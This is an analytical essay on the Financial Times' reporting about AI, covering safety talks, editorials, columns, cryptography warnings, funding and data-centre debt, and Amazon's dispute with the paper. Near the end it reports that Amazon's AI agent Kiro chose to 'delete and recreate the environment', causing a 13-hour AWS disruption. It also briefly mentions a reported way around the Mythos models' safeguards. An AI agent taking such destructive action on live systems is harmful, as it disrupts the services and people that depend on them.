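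Two exclusives in early 2024 revealed more than the coverage of the summit. In January, Murgia reported that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in July and October 2023 to discuss AI safety. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, had arranged the talks, and its chief executive confirmed them on the record. The story showed that American companies were discussing AI safety with Chinese experts before their governments met at Bletchley, although private talks like these are not binding.

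In February the FT reported that companies which had promised at Bletchley to open their models to the institute were pressing it to work faster and to explain what it was testing, how long the tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. The summit had left all of this vague, and companies could still release a model whatever the institute found. Politico reported that April that most of the leading laboratories had yet to give the institute access before release, which supported the FT's account that the promise lacked working rules. A year later testers complained to the FT that OpenAI was giving them only days to test its models.

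In late 2023, Murgia and Thornhill also presented a season of the FT podcast Tech Tonic about superintelligent AI. They gave separate episodes to people who fear the technology and people with utopian hopes for it. This format suits the dispute because the two sides start from different assumptions.

In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, not bias. Its access to American models became a diplomatic issue in 2026, when Washington began restricting them. Chatham House pointed out in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) that limits on foreign access also shut out safety institutes outside the United States.

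### The FT View

In 2025 the paper's commentary already favoured some regulation. *It is time AI started to play by the rules*, an FT piece on FT Chinese, conceded that proposed US state laws had flaws and might slow innovation, but judged them better than doing nothing.

In 2026 the FT published editorials on AI often enough to show a consistent position. QOSHE, a website that indexes opinion columns, lists seven between March and June, of which these six deal with risk or policy:

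| Date in 2026 | Editorial | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | *Iran and the rising perils of AI in warfare* | The world urgently needs limits on lethal autonomous weapons |
| 17 April | *The risks of Mythos are no myth* | America trusts the AI industry too much to police itself |
| 27 May | *Preventing a 'Chernobyl moment' in AI* | Ordering tests of the most capable models would be a good start for the White House |
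| 5 June | *The ethical dilemmas of AI* | The task is to manage the uncertainties of AI |
| 10 June | *Trump's AI fund idea is good politics, but bad economics* | The plan to share AI's gains could do more harm than good |
| 16 June | *The White House's capricious controls on Anthropic* | Opaque US policy could hamper AI development |

The last editorial concerned the US Commerce Department's ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The ban, imposed on 12 June, applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the government believed it had learned of a way around the models' safeguards, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers.

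The FT's complaint in June is consistent with its calls for more government involvement in April and May if the paper wants testing under known rules. A company can prepare for a published test, but not for a letter that arrives on a Friday and orders its product off the market. This view is harder to defend in a real emergency, when officials may have to act before they have written any procedure.

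After the same order, FT reporters published a word count of Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements. About 5 in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI, according to the version Ars Technica republished as *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). A reader who saw only that story might think the FT blamed Anthropic, but the editorial had blamed the White House.

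### Wolf, Thornhill and the doubters

Martin Wolf, the FT's chief economics commentator, wrote three columns on AI in June 2026. The second, which The Irish Times republished as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), concluded that AI is dangerous and that governments should try to regulate it but will probably fail. Wolf worried most about accountability. A court can imprison a criminal chief executive, but Wolf could see no equivalent for an AI system that runs a company or directs an army. He also feared cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

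Wolf took his explanation for the likely failure from the historian Niall Ferguson, who sees two arms races, one between a few American companies and another between the US and China. Ferguson thinks Washington will not restrain the companies while it fears China, so a deal between the two countries has to come first. Wolf therefore proposed a kind of AI disarmament treaty. He did not explain how either side would check the other's compliance. This is harder than with nuclear weapons because a country can copy a model or train one in an ordinary-looking data centre.

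The third column was *We have to manage the AI revolution*. It shows how a reader can mistake a column for an editorial, because FT Chinese's *We have to manage the AI revolution* has no byline. Wolf wrote it, as the Portuguese translation *Administrar a revolucao da IA* (2026) confirms. In it he set out four things governments should do:

- hold owners, managers and officials liable, in criminal as well as civil law, for damage their AI causes
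- require tests before release, as they do for medicines
- agree on testing and liability internationally, ideally with the US and China at the centre
- share out much of the income and wealth that AI creates

Wolf argued that the wide uncertainty about how many jobs AI will destroy is a reason to prepare. He cited an International Labour Organization estimate that only 3.3% of the world's workers are in the most exposed occupations, and contrasted it with the investor Vinod Khosla's prediction that AI will do 80% of the valuable work in 80% of jobs.

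The heads of the leading laboratories endorsed slower development in September 2026. Later that month, Thornhill (2026) argued to people who want to go faster that caution was in their own interest, because if weak rules led to a disaster, an angry public might demand far stricter ones. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published the column in Arabic translation as *التسرع يؤدي إلى إبطاء الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

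Thornhill's example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which public fear halted new American reactor projects for the rest of the century. But rising costs and weak demand had already led utilities to cancel many reactors before the accident.

He then answered two arguments against regulation. The first was that big AI companies want rules to keep out small rivals. He replied that nobody would let a drug company sell untested medicines just because licensing hinders competition, and that the strongest new rivals might make specialised, reliable models, which would pass safety tests easily. The second was that America must beat China. He replied that any lead would be temporary, and cited the technology analyst Dan Wang, who has suggested that Beijing may be happy to let Washington take the early risks and then learn from its mistakes.

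Other writers in the paper think this debate is unrealistic. *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake* (2026) sees no hope of global regulation, because technology companies still act globally and states no longer do. FT Chinese's *AI companies are just companies* reproduces a column arguing that investors would sack Altman or Anthropic's Dario Amodei if either struck a balance between safety and competition that displeased them. The columnist does not doubt Amodei's sincerity but thinks it makes no difference. If that is right, the September promises will last only as long as investors tolerate them, and Wolf's case for binding rules becomes stronger.

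The paper's guest writers often have a direct interest in how AI is regulated. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed early regulation in a June 2026 essay that also invited AI businesses to his country. In a July essay, Altman called for a "simple framework" for governing advanced AI. Hall replied in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that Altman's proposed US-led forum was better than leaving each country to improvise, but he argued for an international agency so that a few companies or powerful states would not decide AI's future alone.

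### The cryptography warnings

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged a faster move to encryption that can resist quantum computers. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published research on a theoretical attack on encryption, so readers could easily assume it had prompted the warning.

The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the FT added that unpublished discoveries by the two companies, rather than Anthropic's published papers, had prompted the warning.

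Two people familiar with the matter also told the FT that the discoveries had not compromised RSA-2048, an encryption standard that protects online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on the record that the work concerned other algorithms in current use and posed no immediate threat. These assurances were useful but narrow, because nobody had named the affected algorithms and Bitcoin, for example, relies on a different kind of cryptography from RSA.

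Public statements soon supported most of the FT's account. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the internet, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported for Axios in *The world is not ending*. In another report, copied in interstice (2026), in *[Linkpost] The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Axios supported The New York Times on the request to pause but could not establish whether every laboratory had complied. The companies' statement did not name RSA-2048, so the FT's claim about it still rested on its two anonymous sources and Whitehouse's broader remark.

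## AI money: funding rounds, bubble fears and reports that moved shares

An AI company can keep an unreleased model secret among its staff, but it has to show its accounts to outsiders to raise money. Investors see a presentation, lenders study the contracts whose income will repay them, and bankers and lawyers read the drafts. The FT's debt and private capital reporters speak to these people about deals in every industry. A technology site that relies mainly on engineers and executives is less able to find out what a lender thinks of a data centre.

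Later events also tend to show whether financial exclusives were right. In February 2023 the FT reported that Google had invested about $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of roughly 10%. In December 2025 it reported that Anthropic had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to prepare for a stock market listing that could come in 2026. Anthropic replied that it had not decided whether or when to list. It published its filing for a listing on 26 October 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*.

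But financial sources usually have money at stake. An investor still negotiating may get a better price after a gloomy story, and a lender that loses a deal may want people to think it turned the deal down.

### Circular deals and data-centre debt

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer that buys its products. In the best-known example, Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. (The industry measures data centres by the power they use, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Fortune (2025) reported that analysts thought the deal could bring Nvidia as much as $500 billion in revenue. On those figures, Nvidia would invest $10 billion for each gigawatt and collect up to $50 billion in sales. OpenAI would have to find the difference,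 up to $40 billion, from customers, lenders or other investors.

Such a deal can be legitimate. Manufacturers have long lent customers the money to buy their equipment, and the arrangement works if the customer's own customers eventually pay. The danger is that Nvidia's sales partly reflect its own spending, so they overstate other people's demand for AI. If OpenAI ran short of money, Nvidia would lose sales while its OpenAI shares fell in value.

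In October 2025 the FT estimated that OpenAI had committed to roughly $1 trillion of deals with Nvidia, Oracle, AMD and CoreWeave. The deals covered more than 20 gigawatts, and OpenAI executives put the cost at about $50 billion per gigawatt. By February 2026 OpenAI's commitments had reached about $1.4 trillion while its annualised revenue was just over $20 billion, according to Fortune (2026). That is about 70 years of revenue at that rate, so the plan only made sense if revenue grew enormously.

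These totals mix firm contracts with plans. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in December 2025 that Nvidia and OpenAI had not yet completed a definitive agreement. In February 2026 the FT reported that Nvidia would buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares instead, and OpenAI announced an investment of that size later that month.

The FT also reported on the borrowing behind AI. In November 2025 it calculated that OpenAI's partners were on course to borrow almost $100 billion for projects tied to the company. OpenAI itself had borrowed little, so much of the risk lay with companies such as Oracle and SoftBank and with their lenders. The following month the FT reported that technology companies had moved more than $120 billion of data-centre spending off their balance sheets by using special purpose vehicles. These are separate companies that borrow money, build a data centre and rent it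 to the technology company, which has to pay the rent but does not list the loan among its debts.

The investor Ruchir Sharma has been one of the FT commentators most worried about the boom. In an October 2025 column, he called America "one big bet on AI" and estimated that AI companies had produced 80% of the year's gains in US shares. The next month, Bryce Elder of the paper's financial blog, FT Alphaville, wrote about an HSBC estimate that OpenAI would need at least $207 billion more by 2030.

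HSBC's analysts were optimistic about AI, and Elder's article included their best argument against calling it a bubble. The world economy produces more than $110 trillion a year, so even slightly faster growth could be worth more than all the spending on data centres. An extra 0.5% of output would be $550 billion a year. But this shows only that the spending could pay off for the world as a whole, as railways and fibre-optic cables did after many of their investors had lost their money.

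### Blue Owl and Oracle's Michigan data centre

On 17 December 2025 the FT reported that Blue Owl Capital would not fund a $10 billion data centre in Saline Township, Michigan, that Oracle planned to rent for OpenAI's use. The investment firm had been the main backer of Oracle's largest American data centres. Such projects typically raised 80% of their money as debt and 20% as equity, according to *Oracle Shares Tumble 5% After Blue Owl Exits* (Sun, 2025). The equity investor and the developer own the site, and Oracle signs a long lease. Equity takes the first losses if a project goes wrong, so lenders want to know who provides it.

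Oracle called the FT's story incorrect but confirmed its main fact in the same statement, which *Developers dispute that financing for Michigan data center project is "in limbo"* (Carmody, 2025) prints in full. Oracle said the developer, Related Digital, had chosen the best equity partner from several candidates, "which in this instance was not Blue Owl". Related Digital said it was "unequivocally false" that Blue Owl had walked away.

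The rest of the report was a mixture:

| The FT's report | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Blue Owl would not fund the project | Correct, as Oracle confirmed the same day |
| Blackstone had held talks about replacing it | Correct, as Blackstone invested in April 2026 |
| Blue Owl disliked the lease and debt terms | Likely, since sources told Reuters and Bloomberg much the same |
| Blue Owl pulled out | Disputed, since the developer said it had chosen someone else |
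| The project was "in limbo" | Partly right, since the financing took four more months but building went ahead |

Reuters, in a report carried by Business Recorder as *Oracle data center plan hit as Blue Owl walks* (2025), had its own source for the failed talks and credited the FT with the news. The dispute over which company rejected the other may never be settled. Both could be telling the truth if Blue Owl asked for better terms and Related Digital found a rival that accepted worse ones.

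Oracle's claim that negotiations were going "according to plan" looks weaker in hindsight. In April 2026 Related Digital (2026) announced $16 billion of financing and said the project was on schedule. The equity came from Related Digital and Blackstone funds, and funds managed by the bond investor PIMCO led the debt. But the talks had lasted months and put the development's future in doubt, according to Bisnow's *Related, Oracle Finalizing $16B Data Center Financing Deal*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. Lenders had demanded changes to the lease so that Oracle would pay even for capacity it didn't use. Blackstone put in about $2 billion, half of what it had first considered, alongside $14 billion of debt. Equity was about an eighth of the total, compared with the usual fifth.

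Readers could rightly take the FT's story to mean that investors had become more nervous about lending against Oracle's promises, but the data centre was not doomed. In January 2026 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen found that projects with Oracle as a tenant were paying up to 4.5 percentage points more interest than the standard rate for data centres.

### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

OpenAI does not publish regular accounts, so investors depend on leaks about its annualised revenue, which is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12. On 29 September 2026 Axios reported that this figure was close to $70 billion, citing people familiar with OpenAI's finances (Mills (2026), in *Scoop*). On 8 October the FT reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors the figure was close to $50 billion. The difference for September would be about $1.7 billion.

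A source soon gave Reuters the same figure as the FT, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Axios also published the lower figure that day in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI declined to comment.

The higher figure for OpenAI's annualized revenue was gross and the lower one net, according to an anonymous source in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026), so the gap did not reflect lost sales. If a business pays a cloud company $100 to use OpenAI's models and the cloud company passes $20 of it to OpenAI, gross revenue is $100 and net revenue is $20. Anthropic reports a gross figure, which was $65 billion in July, so comparing the two companies required a gross figure for OpenAI too.

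Earlier numbers support this explanation. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported that OpenAI's documents put its annualised revenue at the end of July at about $30 billion, not the roughly $40 billion the press had reported (鲍, in *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*). If sales through partners explain the gap, they made up 25% of the gross figure in July and 29% in September. A difference in accounting method would produce a similar gap in both months, while a sudden loss of customers would have shown up only in September.

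Wheatley reported that the documents also showed annualised revenue rising 77% during the third quarter, and revenue from business customers rising 107%. 鲍 described these as increases over a year earlier, which cannot be right for the total. That reading would put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $28 billion in September 2025, well above the roughly $20 billion that Fortune gave for early 2026.

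The source of the confusion is less clear. The Irish Times headline *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) suggests that the $70 billion figure came from OpenAI. According to 鲍, OpenAI's investors calculated it themselves to compare the company with Anthropic. OpenAI misled people if it supplied a gross figure without labelling it as such, but if investors did the conversion, the mistake arose as the number passed from them to reporters and readers.

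The FT's report still mattered because OpenAI has to pay Oracle and its other suppliers out of its own income. Anyone who thought that income was $70 billion had overestimated OpenAI's ability to pay by 40%.

### What the share prices show

AI shares fell sharply on the day of each report:

| | 17 December 2025 | 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | −5.4% | −5.5% |
| CoreWeave | −7.1% | −8% |
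| AMD | −5.3% | −4% |
| Broadcom | −4.5% | −4% |
| Nvidia | −3.8% | −2.9% |
| Nasdaq index | −1.8% | −1.25% |

The December company figures come from Sun, and the index figure comes from TechCentral.ie's *Oracle shares fall after key investor pulls out* (2025). The October figures come from Wheatley.

The FT's reporting may not be the only cause of these falls, since shares fall for many reasons at once. Oracle's shares had already fallen more than 15% in the week before the Blue Owl story, after quarterly results that alarmed investors. On 8 October the main American indexes opened lower before the FT published anything.

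A common first correction is to subtract the market's move from the company's. Oracle fell 3.6 percentage points more than the Nasdaq in December and about 4.3 points more in October. This correction is rough because Oracle's shares usually swing more than the index, so part of the gap would probably have appeared anyway. But AI companies make up much of the Nasdaq, so if the FT's story pulled the whole index down, the subtraction removes some of the story's effect.

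The time of day when the shares fell is better evidence. In October the falls accelerated after the FT's report, which makes it hard to believe the report had no effect. December is harder to interpret, because Oracle's own statement followed quickly. Bloomberg's *Oracle-Blue Owl Decoupling Rattles Markets Ahead of Debt Deluge* (2025) attributed the fall to Blue Owl's absence, which Oracle had just confirmed. CoreWeave fell further than Oracle that day, although it had no part in the Michigan project. Investors may have taken the story as a warning about lending to the whole industry, or other worries may have hit AI shares at the same time.

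A fall in share prices after a report does not show that the report was accurate or that investors understood it. Josh Wein, a portfolio manager at Hennessy Funds, called the December selling an "overreaction". US technology futures, which are bets on where shares will trade, recovered the morning after the revenue report, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026). One possible explanation is that some investors sold on the headline and only later learned about the difference between gross and net revenue.

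Other papers' reports can move shares too. Earlier in 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets for revenue and users. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell almost 10% in Tokyo, and CoreWeave, Nvidia and others also fell, The Next Web reported. OpenAI called the Journal's story "prime clickbait". So many companies depend on OpenAI's ability to pay that any credible paper with bad news about it can probably move their shares. An exclusive mostly affects how soon investors find out. OpenAI had already shown the $50 billion figure to prospective investors, so it would probably have become public before long.

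### OpenAI's funding round

The revenue report came out while OpenAI was asking investors for more money. The company had raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, and wanted another $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. In late October it lowered the valuation it was seeking to $1.25 trillion. On 30 October the FT reported that OpenAI had also cut its fundraising target to about $20 billion, because some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell.

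The FT's sources expected the first stage of the round to raise less than $20 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported separately that OpenAI had secured less than half of the original $30 billion. That report fits the FT's account but does not confirm the new target. OpenAI and several of the investors did not immediately respond to Reuters.

The FT's revenue story may have contributed to the trouble the paper later reported, because it helped push down AI shares on 8 October, and falling shares made investors more cautious. But its effect was probably small. By 30 October the Nasdaq was 7.8% below its record of 6 October, and other bad news had arrived since the story, including a 12% fall in the shares of Google's parent, Alphabet, after its results.

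The FT reported that investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, were likely to be the largest backers. The deal would give OpenAI an option to rent new computing capacity in the region. This resembles the Nvidia deal because some of the money could return to the region it came from, although OpenAI would not have to spend anything there.

In early December the round was still open, and the FT put OpenAI's third-quarter loss at $13 billion, according to Qué!'s *El Financial Times enfría la ronda de financiación de OpenAI* (2026). At that rate, $20 billion would cover less than five months of losses. This comparison is rough, because a reported loss can include non-cash costs, such as shares given to employees. OpenAI also still had money from March, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had called the company well capitalised in early October.

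### Amazon's objections

Amazon has objected to the FT's AI reporting more publicly than most companies. In February 2026 the FT reported that Amazon's AI coding tools had been involved in at least two disruptions at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. Four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, an AI agent that can act without step-by-step instructions, change a system, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The story was commercially awkward because Amazon sells Kiro to customers and planned to spend about $200 billion that year, much of it on AI infrastructure.

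Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error", not AI. It argued that someone had given a role too much access, which could happen with any tool. It also said that the interruption had affected one service in one region and that no customer had asked about it. These details make the incident sound much less serious than a 13-hour outage at the world's largest cloud company. But GeekWire pointed out that the FT's original story already included Amazon's main defence.

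Amazon and the FT disagreed mainly about what counts as a cause. Kiro took the damaging action using access that people had given it. Amazon then began requiring a second person to review such access to live systems, which suggests that the lack of human checks was a large part of the problem. This fits Amazon's explanation, but it also supports the FT's point about letting AI agents act unsupervised.

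The FT seems to have been wrong that the second disruption affected AWS. Amazon called that claim "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

The argument resumed in March, after a series of failures on Amazon's shopping site. The FT reported that an internal document prepared for a meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone had deleted the phrase before the meeting. The FT had seen both versions, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). CNBC also obtained internal documents, in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, acknowledged that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI. He planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site.

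Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal page. Amazon also said the FT had corrected some of its initial claims.

Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, mocked Amazon for defending its AI more energetically than it defends its engineers. Quinn, who advises businesses on cutting their AWS bills, could not recall AWS demanding a correction over an ordinary outage. Amazon's sensitivity does not prove that the FT was right about the cause. The deleted phrase shows that somebody inside Amazon suspected AI-assisted changes, but it comes from an early draft, which is weaker evidence than a finished investigation, and Amazon has not published one.
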